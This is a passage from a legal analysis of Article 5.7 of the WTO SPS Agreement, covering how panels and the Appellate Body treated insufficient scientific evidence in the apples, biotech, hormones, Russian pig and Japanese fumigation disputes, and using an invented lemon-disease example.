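Neven and Weiler (2006) make a different criticism in *One Bad Apple?*, a commentary on the appeal that uses the economics of decisions under risk. They start with a simple model in which a bad outcome, such as an outbreak, has probability *p* without any controls. The government's controls are supposed to reduce *p* to *p\**, the level of risk it chooses to accept. This assumes that somebody can estimate the probabilities. Neven and Weiler use the term "ambiguity" for cases where nobody can, for example because there are competing theories about how a disease develops.

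The commentary argues that the distinction between risk and ambiguity fits the SPS Agreement well, and that it leaves room for one of the usual justifications for precaution. In its view, the evidence on at least one issue in the apple case was ambiguous, which makes the refusal to apply the precautionary principle questionable. It also notes that nobody had refuted Japan's claim that how fire blight crossed the Pacific was unknown. The panel and the Appellate Body apparently assumed that this was irrelevant.

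That complaint is fair, since an island country might well worry about everything that arrives by ship if scientists do not know how a disease crosses oceans. But the assessment concerned the likelihood that fire blight would enter through apples, and the experts had direct evidence on that from orchards, laboratories and long experience of trade in apples with countries free of the disease. They also had a more probable explanation for its spread, which was infected planting material. Scientists can therefore know enough to consider one route very unlikely without knowing how an outbreak started.

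Ambiguity in this sense is also broader than insufficient evidence. When competing theories each support a proper risk assessment, an economist may see ambiguity because there is no single agreed probability. Under WTO law, however, the government can choose between the assessments and must then rely on Article 5.1. The two concepts are most similar when no theory yields a usable estimate.

Neven and Weiler worry more broadly that panels, which are supposed to decide whether controls are necessary to reach *p\**, can end up judging *p\** itself, which is for the government to choose. They would have panels review a measure less strictly when it neither discriminates nor threatens some other fundamental principle, and they think Japan faced a very high standard. But the treaty requires scientific support for all SPS measures, discriminatory or not, and the Appellate Body rejected Japan's request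 that panels give precedence to the importing country's approach to the evidence. Panels are less likely to end up judging *p\** under condition one than under Article 2.2, because whether anyone can estimate *p* is largely separate from how low *p\** should be.

### Should panels lean towards caution?

Prévost's own objection concerns how panels weigh evidence. Japan had argued that the panel should have given the experts' warnings more weight. The Appellate Body replied that weighing evidence is for the panel, and that Japan had not shown that the panel lacked objectivity. Prévost concludes from this that a panel has no duty to err on the side of caution. She thinks this causes a practical problem, because a government that sincerely believes in a risk will be reluctant to drop its protection after losing. She argues that governments would find it easier to comply if panels, when in doubt,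 gave more weight to reliable evidence of a need for caution.

Later events support her prediction. After the ruling became binding in December 2003, Japan reduced only three of its requirements and cited new studies to support the rest. The United States went back to a panel, whose report the WTO issued on 23 June 2005. Prévost recounts that the panel found Japan still in breach and that the two governments then settled. Japan dropped every requirement that did not help ensure that only ripe, symptomless apples entered the country.

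It is much less clear that a presumption of caution would have changed the result. It matters when a panel is in doubt, and the experts left little doubt that ripe apples were an unlikely source of the disease. Their warnings concerned how quickly to dismantle the controls, which is a question about remedies. The first panel allowed for that question by noting that some of Japan's requirements might be lawful individually or in combination. The eventual settlement was consistent with the experts' advice because it kept the checks on the kind of apple that might carry the disease.

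### Telling missing evidence from disputed evidence

An invented example shows how a ministry might test its own case. Suppose a fungus called grey ring is killing lemon trees in one country. A neighbouring country, which also grows lemons but has never had the disease, wants to suspend imports of fresh lemons. Scientists have published sixty papers on grey ring, nearly all about infected wood. Two teams have looked for it on picked fruit. One found spores on three lemons in a hundred and the other found none, but both used a test that cannot distinguish living spores from dead ones. Nobody has studied whether the spores survive three weeks in a refrigerated ship, or whether they can spread from discarded peel to a tree.

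1. What would the risk assessment have to estimate? It would have to estimate the likelihood that grey ring enters, establishes itself or spreads through fresh lemons, under each control the ministry might use, and the damage that would follow. "The risk from grey ring" is too broad, because young trees may be far more dangerous than fruit.

2. Which steps lack reliable evidence? The sixty papers help with the damage to trees. They are no help with survival at sea or infection from peel, and the two fruit surveys cannot show whether any living spores were present. The length of the bibliography does not fill these gaps.

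3. Could a competent assessor reach a rough answer anyway? If every related fungus died within days in cold storage, a scientist might reasonably call the likelihood low, and the evidence would probably be sufficient. Suppose instead that related fungi vary widely, and that independent plant pathologists say they cannot responsibly call the likelihood either low or high. The evidence is then missing.

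4. Do scientists have competing answers, or no answer? Neither team in the example has estimated the risk from imported lemons. If one had found it negligible and the other serious, each on the basis of sound trials, the evidence would be disputed. The ministry should then consider whether the more worrying assessment is specific enough to support its measure under Article 5.1.

5. What result would close the gap? Here it would be a trial that puts lemons carrying living spores through three weeks of cold storage and then leaves the peel beside young trees. If the ministry cannot name any such result, it is probably relying on the uncertainty that always remains. If it can, it should watch for the result, because a panel will count a trial published after the ban began.

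## Condition one where a risk assessment already exists

If someone has already assessed a risk, a government that invokes Article 5.7 must explain why evidence that was sufficient for that assessment is now insufficient. The EC tried to do this in two disputes. In *EC–Biotech*, its own scientific committees had cleared crops that some of its member states then banned. In *US–Continued Suspension*, an international expert committee had assessed hormones used in cattle. Both panels found the evidence sufficient, but the Appellate Body reversed the hormones finding, mainly because the panel had set the threshold for insufficiency too high.

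### National bans on approved crops

One panel heard three complaints, from the United States, Canada and Argentina, about European controls on genetically modified crops. Its report, the WTO's *European Communities* (2006), covers an alleged general moratorium on approvals, measures affecting the approval of particular products, and bans by individual member states. According to *Decision on EU Biotech Strengthens WTO Rules Based System*, a post from the Global Farmer Network, a farmers' advocacy group, the panel found undue delay for 24 of 27 products and examined nine national bans, in Austria, France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg.

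The findings on Article 5.7 concern the nine bans. The panel treated the moratorium as a procedural decision that delayed final approvals but was not itself an SPS measure.

Before the EC approved the banned types of maize and oilseed rape, an authority in one member state had assessed each product and an EC scientific committee had reassessed it. As Lang recounts, these assessors found the products essentially free of risk and recorded no disagreement that could support a ban. The member states criticised the assessments. Austria objected that nobody had examined T25 maize under realistic conditions, and argued that some of its risks were "incalculable in principle". Germany listed possible effects of Bt-176 maize that the assessors had not examined. Greece pointed out that people there gather and eat wild plants, which might acquire herbicide resistance from Topas, a modified oilseed rape.

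The bans also had opponents inside the EC, which was defending them at the WTO. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) recalls that the European Commission, the EC's executive, followed the scientific committees' advice and proposed in 2004 that the states lift their bans, but a majority of member states did not support the proposal.

The panel asked whether the evidence allowed a risk assessment of the kind Article 5.1 requires. It presumed from the existing assessments that the evidence was sufficient, and the EC failed to rebut that presumption for any of the nine bans. In the Greek case, the scientific committee reviewed Greece's objections in 1999 and found nothing new that would change its original assessment. The EC argued that Greece's legislators had particular concerns and could find the evidence insufficient "for their purposes". The panel saw "no apparent link" between a legislator's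 protection goals and the task of assessing whether a risk exists and how large it is.

Since the evidence was sufficient, the bans had to satisfy Article 5.1, which they also failed to do. The only assessments available had found no evidence of harm, so they could hardly support a ban. Part of the panel's reasoning was that the states had not explained, by reference to the assessments, how and why they judged the risks differently, and that the EC had not identified uncertainties in the assessments that would warrant a ban. Lang infers that a government that did these things could rely on an assessment it partly disagreed with. He considers this a clever compromise but thinks the panel applied it too strictly, because the states had made substantial criticisms.

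Lang's objection to the Greek ruling concerns condition one. The scientific committee had decided whether Greece's information changed its assessment, but the panel had to decide whether anyone had assessed, or could assess, the risk from eating those wild plants. By relying on the committee's answer, the panel in effect treated an assessment of some risks as proof that the evidence was sufficient to assess them all. Lang concedes that the EC does not seem to have repeated the point about wild plants when it argued under Article 5.7.

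To meet condition one, Greece had to show both that the assessment had a gap and that nobody could fill it from the available evidence.

The EC also cited the Biosafety Protocol, a treaty on the movement of genetically modified organisms. Under its Article 10(6), a lack of certainty due to "insufficient relevant scientific information and knowledge" does not prevent an importing country from making a decision about such an organism. The wording resembles condition one, but according to the WTO report, the EC did not explain how the provision related to the WTO treaties. The panel considered the provision but did not find it necessary or appropriate to rely on it.

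### Five hormones and an international committee

After losing *EC–Hormones* in 1998, the EC commissioned 17 studies on six growth hormones. One of its scientific committees reviewed the results in 1999 and confirmed its conclusions in 2000 and 2002. In September 2003 the EC adopted a new directive that permanently banned meat from cattle treated with oestradiol-17β for growth promotion and provisionally banned meat from cattle treated with the other five hormones for that purpose. The EC defended the permanent ban under Article 5.1 and the provisional ban under Article 5.7. Of the five provisionally banned hormones, testosterone and progesterone occur naturally in the body, and trenbolone acetate, zeranol and melengestrol acetate (MGA) are synthetic.

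The committee had concluded in 1999 that the state of knowledge on the five hormones "did not allow a quantitative estimate of the risk". That alone would not meet condition one, because a qualitative assessment can be adequate. But the EC also considered the available information inadequate to complete any assessment.

The EC had to address existing assessments of all five hormones by JECFA, an expert committee of the UN's food and health agencies whose evaluations Codex uses to set food standards. Codex had adopted standards for four of the hormones and was still working on a standard for the fifth, MGA. The United States added that the EC itself had argued in the first hormones case that the evidence on these five was sufficient for a risk assessment.

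The panel accepted that sufficient evidence can later become insufficient. But where international standards exist, it required a "critical mass" of new evidence that calls into question "the fundamental precepts of previous knowledge and evidence". When the EC asked where this test came from, the panel cited a dictionary entry on nuclear chain reactions. It explained that the new evidence did not have to be enough for a new risk assessment, but did have to be "at the origin of a change in the understanding of a scientific issue".

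The panel then went through the gaps the EC had identified, first those common to all five hormones and then those specific to each. The WTO report on the appeal summarises its answers, and several show how an assessor can work around missing data:

- Nobody had measured how much of the synthetic hormones the human body absorbs from meat. JECFA had assumed that it absorbs all of them, so a measured figure could not reveal a larger risk.
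- Cancer takes years to develop and has many causes, which makes it hard to trace to hormones in meat. Researchers can still study long-term effects in animals given much higher doses.
- Dr Guttenplan, one of the panel's experts, said that nobody could yet set an accurate safe daily intake for trenbolone. He later clarified that an assessment was still possible and would only be less accurate.
- Nearly all the residue studies on MGA dated from the 1960s and 1970s. Neither expert who noted their age said that they were no longer valid.

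The panel concluded that the EC had not shown that the evidence was insufficient for any of the five hormones. It added that the EC could still complete its risk assessments and adopt a measure under Article 5.1.

### Disagreement and doubt

On appeal, the Appellate Body kept the *Japan–Apples* definition of insufficient evidence but rejected much of the panel's reasoning based on it. Paragraph 677 of the official WTO report contains two of the Appellate Body's main rulings.

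Scientific controversy alone does not make evidence insufficient, because Article 5.1 allows a government to rely on a minority assessment. When the government decides whether the evidence is insufficient, it must also consider the relevant evidence from every qualified and respected source, including studies it dislikes.

The second ruling concerns a qualified and respected view that casts doubt on the link between the evidence and the conclusions about risk. If that doubt prevents a sufficiently objective assessment, a government may adopt a provisional measure based on that view, even though other scientists disagree.

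Suppose one toxicologist concludes from a set of blood tests that a hormone residue is harmful, and another concludes from the same tests that it is harmless. A government can adopt the more worrying assessment and rely on Article 5.1. Now suppose a third toxicologist argues that the tests cannot detect the hormone at the levels that matter. She has no estimate of her own, but if she is right, neither of the other estimates has a sound basis, and Article 5.7 may apply. This largely resolves how to treat respected scientists' doubts about the mainstream assessment when they offer no rival assessment, a case that fits poorly under Article 5.1.

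In paragraph 681, the Appellate Body rejected the EC's further argument that a measure must either be based on a risk assessment or fall under Article 5.7 because the evidence is insufficient. The evidence may be sufficient for an assessment that finds no risk, or a risk below the level the government has chosen to accept. In that case, neither basis supports a restriction.

Lang complained that two findings in the panel report created a practical difficulty for governments. The panel first found too little evidence linking hormone residues to harm to satisfy Article 5.1, then found that the EC had not shown the evidence to be insufficient under Article 5.7. The two findings concerned different hormones, so they did not contradict each other. Even for a single hormone, evidence can be too weak to support a ban but still sufficient for a risk assessment.

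### How much new evidence is enough

The EC objected that a "critical mass" test gave too much weight to quantity, because a single good study might be enough to cast doubt on an assessment. Canada replied that a single study could still meet the test, and that the test was rightly demanding because the evidence had already supported international standards. Both Canada and the United States accepted that sufficient evidence could become insufficient. The United States cited a new pathway for a risk, and Canada cited harmful effects at lower doses and new sources of exposure.

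In paragraph 703, the Appellate Body described scientific change as a spectrum from small advances at the margins to rare paradigm shifts. Small advances do not make sufficient evidence insufficient, and neither does the mere possibility of further research, which always exists. The Appellate Body read the panel's words about "fundamental precepts" as requiring a paradigm shift, and considered that requirement "too inflexible".

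A government may act if new evidence from a qualified and respected source casts doubt on whether the existing body of evidence still permits a sufficiently objective assessment. The new evidence does not have to displace the old entirely. On this basis, the Appellate Body reversed the "critical mass" test in paragraph 712.

Its main illustration was a 1994 study by Klein and colleagues, which used a test for oestradiol about 100 times more sensitive than the usual one. The study found that children have much less natural oestradiol before puberty than scientists had thought, so the same residue in meat is a proportionally larger addition for them. One of the panel's experts, Dr Sippell, called the new methods a "quantum leap" and considered the available data insufficient.

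The panel had discounted the Klein study because nobody had yet properly validated its test and because it measured only oestradiol, which the provisional ban did not cover. The Appellate Body found that the panel had again looked for a paradigm shift and had paid too little attention to its own experts. Even Dr Boobis, who questioned the test, accepted that boys' oestradiol levels were probably lower than previously thought, though not as low as Klein had reported. The EC's scientists had also relied on uncertainty about children's natural hormone levels when they concluded that nobody could set a safe threshold for any of the six hormones. The panel should therefore have explored whether the study mattered for the other five.

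The Appellate Body ruled only that the panel should have applied a less demanding test to the Klein study. It did not find that the study made the evidence insufficient, and a government that cites the case for that finding overstates the ruling.

### International assessments as evidence

The panel's high threshold came partly from its view of international standards. Under Article 3.2, measures that conform to such standards are presumed consistent with the SPS Agreement. The panel reasoned that the risk assessments behind the standards must therefore meet the Agreement's requirements, and that JECFA must have had sufficient evidence to carry them out. It then used JECFA's results as a "benchmark" for judging the EC's claims.

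According to the WTO report, this gave Article 3.2 an effect it does not have. The presumption protects governments that follow an international standard, but it does not make condition one harder to meet for governments that seek a higher level of protection, as Article 3.3 allows. Article 5.7 also lets governments base provisional measures on information from international organisations, which would make little sense if an international assessment always ruled such measures out. The science behind an old assessment may also have become invalid or insufficient since it was made.

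A complaining government can still submit JECFA's assessments, with the supporting studies, as evidence that a risk assessment is possible, and the defending government can try to rebut them. The Appellate Body held that they have "probative value" but are "not dispositive" (para. 697). It also rejected the EC's claim that the panel had treated them as conclusive, because the panel had gone on to examine the EC's specific points.

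In practice, an existing risk assessment will often be hard to overcome, because the complainant can point to a body of experts who completed the kind of assessment that the defending government says nobody can do. The government then needs to explain which part of that work is no longer reliable and why the experts' conclusion depends on it.

### What the chosen level of protection can change

The EC said that it aimed for no risk from unnecessary hormone residues in meat, and that JECFA's evidence was not good enough for a government with that aim. The panel answered that the sufficiency of the evidence "must be disconnected from the intended level of protection", reasoning that the size of a risk does not depend on how much risk people are willing to accept.

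The Appellate Body reversed this finding but accepted part of the reasoning. A government that wants more protection than an international standard provides may need to study things the international body did not, so its chosen level of protection can affect the scope and method of its risk assessment. For example, an international body might assess a residue for the average adult. A government that wants to protect the most sensitive children would need data on children, and those data might not exist.

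But the chosen level of protection "does not pre-determine the outcome", the Appellate Body wrote in paragraph 686, and deciding whether the evidence is sufficient must remain a "rigorous and objective process". Otherwise, a government could meet condition one simply by announcing that it accepted no risk. In the example, the government would still have to show that the missing data on children prevented an adequate assessment.

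The correction also weakens part of *EC–Biotech*, because the hormones panel had based its own finding on that panel's remark that protection goals have no apparent link to risk assessment. After 2008, Greece's argument about its legislators' concerns would deserve a fuller answer, at least where those concerns called for research that the EC's committees had not considered.

### A ban neither cleared nor condemned

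After reversing the panel, the Appellate Body declined to apply the correct test itself because the panel's analysis had so many flaws and the parties disagreed so sharply about the facts. It also found that the panel had infringed the EC's right to due process. The institutional affiliations of Dr Boobis and another expert, Dr Boisseau, had compromised their appointment, and the panel had relied on both throughout its analysis of the five hormones.

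The Appellate Body therefore made no finding on whether the provisional ban was consistent with Article 5.7. It left the 1998 rulings against the EC in force and recommended that the parties begin new proceedings to decide whether the EC had complied. Neither side can cite the case as proof that the evidence on the five hormones was sufficient or insufficient.

### Whether the ruling widened Article 5.7

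Lang, writing before the appeal, feared that governments could rarely use Article 5.7 if every completed risk assessment triggered the higher threshold of the "critical mass" test. The panel had noted that somebody can always go through the steps of an assessment in some form. Lang proposed that new evidence should be enough if it gives a regulator "good reason to doubt the reliability or conclusiveness" of the evidence behind the earlier assessment. The Appellate Body adopted a similar test a few months later, but it requires showing that an objective assessment is no longer possible, which is harder than showing a good reason for doubt.

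Vecchione describes the dispute as opening the gateway to "a new epistemology of science at the WTO". She has a point about evidence, since a government can now succeed by undermining an existing assessment without proving a different conclusion. But the *Japan–Apples* definition of insufficiency did not change. The ruling is better understood as removing an extra requirement that the panel had added for risks that had already been assessed.

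It is less clear whether a government can rely on a new critique of old data. Lang treats this as the hardest case, because policymakers may lose confidence in an assessment when someone exposes a flawed assumption, even without a new experiment. In paragraph 703 the Appellate Body refers to "new evidence", which suggests that a critique is not enough, but in paragraph 677 it refers to a qualified and respected "view". The wording of paragraph 677 fits the purpose of the test better, since an assessment based on a faulty method is unreliable however the fault was discovered. The Appellate Body also drew on testimony of this kind from Dr De Brabander, who had told the panel that he could not call JECFA's data bad, only that "you don't know that they are good" until someone checks them with modern methods. A cautious government would still check the old data with modern methods, or find someone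 who has done so.

Some criticisms would fail on either reading. One is Austria's claim that certain risks are incalculable in principle. The Appellate Body treats scientific evidence as insufficient only until better evidence arrives, so a permanent limit on what science can predict is a poor basis for a provisional measure.

The invented lemon disease, grey ring, shows how these rulings might work together. Suppose an international body has assessed the disease and rated imported lemons a negligible risk, relying on surveys that found no living spores on the fruit. A later survey that finds spores on one lemon in ten thousand is a small advance, and an assessor could take it into account. A laboratory finding that the surveys' test misses most living spores is more serious, because the surveys no longer support the rating. The exporting country would probably reply that an assessor can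 assume every lemon carries spores, much as JECFA assumed full absorption, and still call the risk negligible if spores die in cold storage. The ministry's claim of insufficient evidence then depends on whether reliable data on cold storage exist.

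## Condition two: acting on available pertinent information

Condition two requires a government to base its provisional measure on "available pertinent information". This evidence may be too limited for a risk assessment, but it must indicate a possible risk, so a gap in the science does not by itself justify restricting trade.

The fullest explanation of this limit is in paragraphs 677 to 681 of the WTO Appellate Body report on *US–Continued Suspension*, the second hormones dispute. The Appellate Body interpreted condition two there but did not apply it, so a government can cite the passage for the condition's meaning, but not as an example of a measure that met or failed it.

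### The safety valve

According to the Appellate Body, a government may use Article 5.7 when it has "some evidentiary basis" for thinking that a risk may exist, but too little evidence for a risk assessment. It called the provision a "temporary 'safety valve'" for governments that cannot yet meet the stricter standards of Articles 2.2 and 5.1.

Canada introduced the phrase in its challenge to the EC's ban, using it to argue that a government cannot make evidence insufficient just by accepting less risk than others do. The Appellate Body adopted the phrase but did not fully accept Canada's argument.

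Condition two sets a lower standard than a risk assessment for a pest or disease, which has to evaluate likelihood. A possibility is enough if there is some evidence for it. Requiring evidence excludes the theoretical uncertainty that exists for every product.

The Appellate Body stated in paragraph 681 that a measure is "unwarranted even on a provisional basis" where no pertinent scientific information indicates a risk. This may be the case for a product that nobody has studied, because the evidence is insufficient to assess its risk and nothing suggests that it is dangerous.

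This limit is mostly consistent with the *Japan–Apples* panel's view that the drafters meant Article 5.7 for cases with "little, or no, reliable evidence". If there is no evidence at all, a government has nothing on which to base a measure. But the panel referred only to reliable evidence, and a badly controlled trial may be useless for estimating a risk and still give a government good reason to suspect one.

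How much information a government needs probably also depends on the danger. The Appellate Body wrote that all four conditions must be interpreted in light of the precautionary principle, and that in an emergency a government will act on "limited information". The government still needs some information, however. The Appellate Body set out this lower limit in the next paragraph, so precaution is unlikely to remove it.

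### What counts as pertinent information

Article 5.7 names international organisations and the SPS measures of other members as sources of information. It introduces them with the word "including", so a government may also use other sources.

A government can use an international organisation's findings to support a provisional measure even when it disagrees with the organisation's conclusion. Suppose an international committee concludes that a feed additive is safe at normal doses, but also reports tumours in rats at high doses. An exporting country would cite the conclusion to show that a risk assessment is possible. The importing government could cite the tumours as a sign of risk, but would then have to explain under condition one why the committee's estimate for normal doses was unreliable.

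Relying on other governments' measures requires more care. The Appellate Body referred to information "deriving from" those measures, which suggests that the data and reasoning behind a ban are useful, not the mere fact that it exists. Otherwise, governments could copy one another's bans and cite them as support without any of them having seen a sign of danger. A ministry that wants to rely on a foreign ban should therefore ask for the reasons behind it. Annex B requires every WTO member to have an enquiry point that answers other members' reasonable questions about its SPS measures.

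Partial studies are not on the treaty's list, but they fit the Appellate Body's description of evidence that exists but is not enough for a risk assessment. It is less clear how specific they must be. In the first hormones dispute, the EC relied on studies that showed a general risk of cancer. The Appellate Body found that they did not address "the particular kind of risk here at stake", so they could not support the ban under Article 5.1. Such studies might still be pertinent under condition two, because a government that had specific studies on every point would be close to having a risk assessment and would have less need of Article 5.7.

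A scientist's criticism of existing work is the hardest kind of information to classify. Under paragraph 677, a respected scientist's doubts about the existing evidence can support a provisional measure. But a critic can show that a safety test was faulty without offering any sign of harm, and paragraph 678 requires some indication of a risk. The two paragraphs are easiest to reconcile if that indication may come from another source. For example, a toxicologist may argue that the usual tests fail to detect a hormone residue at the levels that matter. If other research has linked large doses of the residue to cancer, a government has both an indication of risk and a reason to doubt earlier findings of safety. If nothing has linked the residue to harm, her criticism shows uncertainty but not the indication of risk that paragraph 678 requires.

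The treaty refers to "information", but the Appellate Body used the term "scientific information" when it described the minimum required. If a ministry has only press reports or a farmer's photographs, it should therefore ask a scientist to explain in writing why this material suggests a risk.

An exporter's failure to supply data is even weaker support for a provisional measure. The WTO panel report *Panama* concerns Panamanian restrictions on food from Costa Rica. According to The Tico Times' *WTO Rules in Favor of Costa Rica in Trade Dispute Against Panama* (2024), Panama argued that its measures were provisional because there was "insufficient scientific evidence" from Costa Rica about strawberries, pineapples, bananas and plantains, and the panel rejected the argument. The newspaper does not link the rejection to condition two, but the argument as reported is clearly weak on that condition,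 because missing data about a fruit is not evidence that it carries a pest. Panama's notice of appeal at the WTO shows that it has since appealed parts of the report to the vacant Appellate Body, so the ruling is not binding.

### How closely the measure must fit

Condition two requires a government to have pertinent information and to base its provisional measure on it. The Appellate Body explained that there must be "a rational and objective relationship" between the information about a risk and the measure.

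The wording is close to the test for sufficient evidence under Article 2.2, which the Appellate Body described in 1999 as "a rational *or* objective relationship". The Appellate Body did not explain why it changed "or" to "and" when it applied the phrase to Article 5.7, and it may not have intended the change. A careful drafter would satisfy both "rational" and "objective" by explaining how the information leads to the measure in a way that an outsider can check.

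As under Article 2.2, the nature of the measure and the quality and quantity of the evidence probably affect how closely the measure must relate to the available information, although that information will by definition be incomplete. If so, a single uncertain report would support extra inspections more easily than a complete ban, unless the possible harm was grave or irreversible.

Condition two requires that the available information support this kind of restriction on these goods. Whether a less restrictive measure would be enough is a separate question under Article 5.6. For example, a ban on fresh fruit from an infected region might fit the information well but still fail Article 5.6 because cold treatment would work equally well.

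### Russia's bans on European pigs

In *Russia–Pigs*, Russia had a clear sign of danger but imposed a much wider ban than that sign seemed to justify. After outbreaks of African swine fever, a contagious pig disease, it stopped accepting live pigs, pork and certain other pig products from the entire European Union. It also imposed separate bans on Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, the four member states where the disease had appeared.

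The panel reported in August 2016. According to the WTO's *Russian Federation* (2017), the Appellate Body's report on the appeal, the panel found that neither the EU-wide ban nor the four national bans fell within Article 5.7, and that Russia had not based any of them on a risk assessment. Neither side appealed the Article 5.7 findings, so the Appellate Body listed them without reviewing them or giving the panel's reasons. Its report therefore does not establish which of the four conditions Russia failed, but the facts are still a useful test of condition two.

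The panel traced the EU-wide ban to the veterinary certificates that Russia had negotiated with the EU, one of which dates from 2006. The certificates required the whole EU except Sardinia to have been free of the disease for three years. Once Lithuania had outbreaks, no member state could meet that requirement, so Russia refused pork from Portugal as well as Lithuania.

The outbreaks were pertinent information about pigs raised near them. The certificate requirement, however, was a rule the two sides had agreed on years earlier, and it contained no information about where the disease was in 2014. To meet condition two for the EU-wide ban, Russia would have needed information suggesting that pigs from the rest of the EU might also be infected.

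The available information increasingly suggested the opposite. The panel found that between 7 February and 11 September 2014, the EU objectively demonstrated that there were areas outside the four countries that were free of the disease and likely to remain so. The panel made this finding under Article 6, which requires governments to adapt their measures to the disease conditions of particular regions. But the same data also weaken any link between the outbreaks and a ban on the whole EU.

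Russia's best counterargument is that condition two concerns the adoption of a measure, and Russia did not have all of the EU's data when it first stopped imports. A contagious disease had just crossed a border, and Russia could reasonably have said that it did not know how far the disease had spread. A halt of a few weeks while it found out would have been much easier to defend than a ban that continued after the data arrived.

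The four national bans matched the outbreaks better, but they also covered products treated to destroy the virus. The panel found that Russia had not based this part of the bans on the World Organisation for Animal Health's standards for such products. An outbreak on a Polish farm is a good reason to worry about live pigs and raw pork from the area, but it gives little reason to worry about pork that has been effectively treated.

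Latvia's untreated products were the exception. The panel found that Russia had based this part of its ban on the international standards, and that the EU had not shown that any area of Latvia was likely to remain free of the disease. Russia thus had both an outbreak and information from a relevant international organisation, which looks like a sound basis under condition two. The ban still fell outside Article 5.7. A measure based on good information can fail another condition, and detailed international standards on a disease may themselves be evidence that a risk assessment is possible.

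### Enough to suspect, too little to assess

Condition two requires a government to show that it knows enough to suspect a risk, while condition one requires it to show that it knows too little to assess that risk. Every study the government adds as evidence of the risk can also help the exporting country argue that an assessment is possible. But if the government stresses how little is known, it may fail to show any indication of a risk.

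The range between the two limits depends on how strict each one is. In the hormones appeal, the EC argued that the panel's "critical mass" test for new evidence left no range, because it implied that scientific evidence goes directly from insufficient to complete, with no transitional period in which Article 5.7 could apply. The Appellate Body rejected that test, which made more room for provisional measures against previously assessed risks. It did not lower the other limit, so those measures still need some evidence of a risk.

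New research can take a measure out of this range in either direction. If it makes a proper risk assessment possible, the government has to rely on Article 5.1. If it shows that the original warning was a mistake, nothing supports the restriction.

A ministry can usually satisfy both conditions by being precise about what it knows and what it does not. The sign of danger and the gap in the evidence should concern different steps in the way harm might occur. For example, a ministry might say that surveys found a pest on fruit at harvest, but that nobody has tested whether the pest survives three weeks in cold storage on the journey. The survey finding gives a panel a reason for the measure, and the missing test explains why no assessment exists. A ministry that says only that a pest is very dangerous and that it knows very little about it leaves both claims open to challenge.

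### Three measures against grey ring

The invented lemon disease, grey ring, illustrates the difference. Suppose again that the first of two surveys found spores on picked lemons but could not show whether the spores were alive, and that independent scientists cannot rate the likelihood of an outbreak. The importing ministry considers three measures.

The first measure temporarily suspends imports of fresh lemons from the provinces where trees are dying. The spores found in the first survey indicate a possible risk, even though some or all of them may have been dead. A second importing country has also restricted the lemons, and when the ministry asks why, that country sends records of spores its inspectors found on peel at the port. The measure should meet condition two because it covers the fruit on which people have found spores and the places where the disease is present. An exporter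 could still object under Article 5.6 that the ministry should have accepted peeled fruit.

The second measure is a suspension of avocados from the same provinces. Nobody has looked for grey ring on avocados, so scientists could not assess the risk and condition one is met. But the measure fails condition two because nothing indicates a risk. Nobody has seen a sick avocado tree, even on farms that grow both crops, and no related fungus attacks avocados. The only argument in the ministry's file is that no study has ruled out the risk. If a grower found spores on avocado leaves next month, the ministry would have some information to act on and could reconsider.

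The third measure is a ban on bottled lemon juice. The ministry has the same surveys and port records, which are pertinent information, but they all concern spores on the peel of fresh lemons. Bottlers heat the juice enough to kill every fungus of this type, and the ministry plans to keep admitting fresh lemons because local shops depend on them. The ban would restrict a product that the information does not link to the disease and leave the suspected route open, so it has no rational and objective relationship to the surveys. More evidence of spores on peel would not fix this. The ministry would have to apply the measure to fresh fruit or find some reason to think that the disease can travel in juice.

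## Condition three: seeking the missing information

*Japan–Agricultural Products II* is the main ruling on a government's duty to seek additional information. Japan had received test data on fumigated fruit for years, but it lost because the data did not address whether its rule was needed.

### The moth and the fumigation chamber

The codling moth is a pest of apples and walnuts that sometimes attacks cherries and nectarines. The female lays her eggs on leaves, nuts or fruit, and the larvae usually burrow inside the nut or fruit. They later crawl out to spin cocoons on the bark or in the litter below the tree. The moth is common throughout the temperate zone, which includes most of Japan, but both governments agreed that Japan did not have it.

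Japan therefore banned eight products that can carry the moth: apples, cherries, peaches (including nectarines), walnuts, apricots, pears, plums and quinces. As with fire blight, Japan would lift the ban for an equally effective alternative, which in practice meant fumigating the fruit in a chamber with methyl bromide, a pesticide gas. The gas killed the larvae, and apples also went into cold storage, which killed the eggs.

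The WTO's panel report describes two sets of guidelines that Japan's agriculture ministry developed in 1987. One covered the first variety of a fruit. The exporter had to identify the stage of the moth's life that best resisted the gas, choose a dose, and show in a test that it killed all 30,000 insects. The exporter then repeated the test on 10,000 more in front of Japanese experts.

The other set covered every additional variety of the same fruit. The exporter had to run small tests comparing the new variety with one that Japan had already approved. If the gas worked equally well on both, the exporter still had to repeat the 10,000-insect test on one representative variety. If it worked significantly less well on the new variety, the exporter had to develop a new treatment and test it on a large scale.

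The United States accepted that it had to prove that the treatment worked on the first variety, but objected to the tests on additional varieties, which it said took two to four years each. It had tested seven varieties of apple, nine of cherry, four of walnut and ten of nectarine. The treatment for one variety had worked on every other variety of the same fruit. The panel found that no country had ever had to change a treatment because of a new variety.

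### Two ways to measure a fumigation

Japan answered that variety might still matter because fruit soaks up some of the gas, a process called sorption. A variety with more oil or a rougher surface might soak up more, leaving less gas in the chamber to kill the moths. Japan relied on two kinds of measurement to support this hypothesis.

One was the gas concentration multiplied by time, written CxT. A two-hour treatment averaging 34 grams of gas per cubic metre has a CxT value of 68 gram-hours per cubic metre. Dr Ducom, one of the panel's three experts, gave 68 as the value from the confirmatory test on nectarines. If a variety absorbed enough gas to reduce the average to 25 grams, the value would fall to 50 and some larvae might survive.

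The other measurement was LD50, the dose that kills half the insects in a test. Researchers estimate it by exposing small groups of insects to several doses and counting the deaths at each. If the LD50 is 10 grams for moths in one variety and 12 grams for moths in another, the second variety may be protecting them from the gas.

LD50 is a poor guide to quarantine, however, because it measures the dose that kills half the moths, and quarantine has to kill nearly all of them. Japan's test on 30,000 insects approximated a kill rate of 99.9968%, or about 32 survivors in a million. Mr Taylor, another of the experts, said that LD50 is less useful for comparing treatments at such high kill rates. Dr Heather, the third, added that the margin of error becomes very wide at extreme doses.

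Japan submitted six studies. Three found that CxT values differed between varieties of walnut or nectarine, and three found that LD50 values differed between varieties of nectarine or cherry. In one test of six American nectarine varieties, moths in Summer Grand were easier to kill than moths in the others.

The experts accepted that the results differed but saw no evidence that variety was the cause. Leaks in the chamber, the amount of fruit, the packaging, the season and the ripeness of the fruit could each have caused such differences. A study by the ministry's own research station compared apples stored for one month with apples stored for three.

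Dr Ducom was almost as critical of the United States. He thought assuming one treatment would work on all varieties was "no more scientific" than assuming the opposite, and he regretted that nobody had set up a research programme to test the question. Japan was responsible for doing that research if it wanted to keep its rule under Article 5.7.

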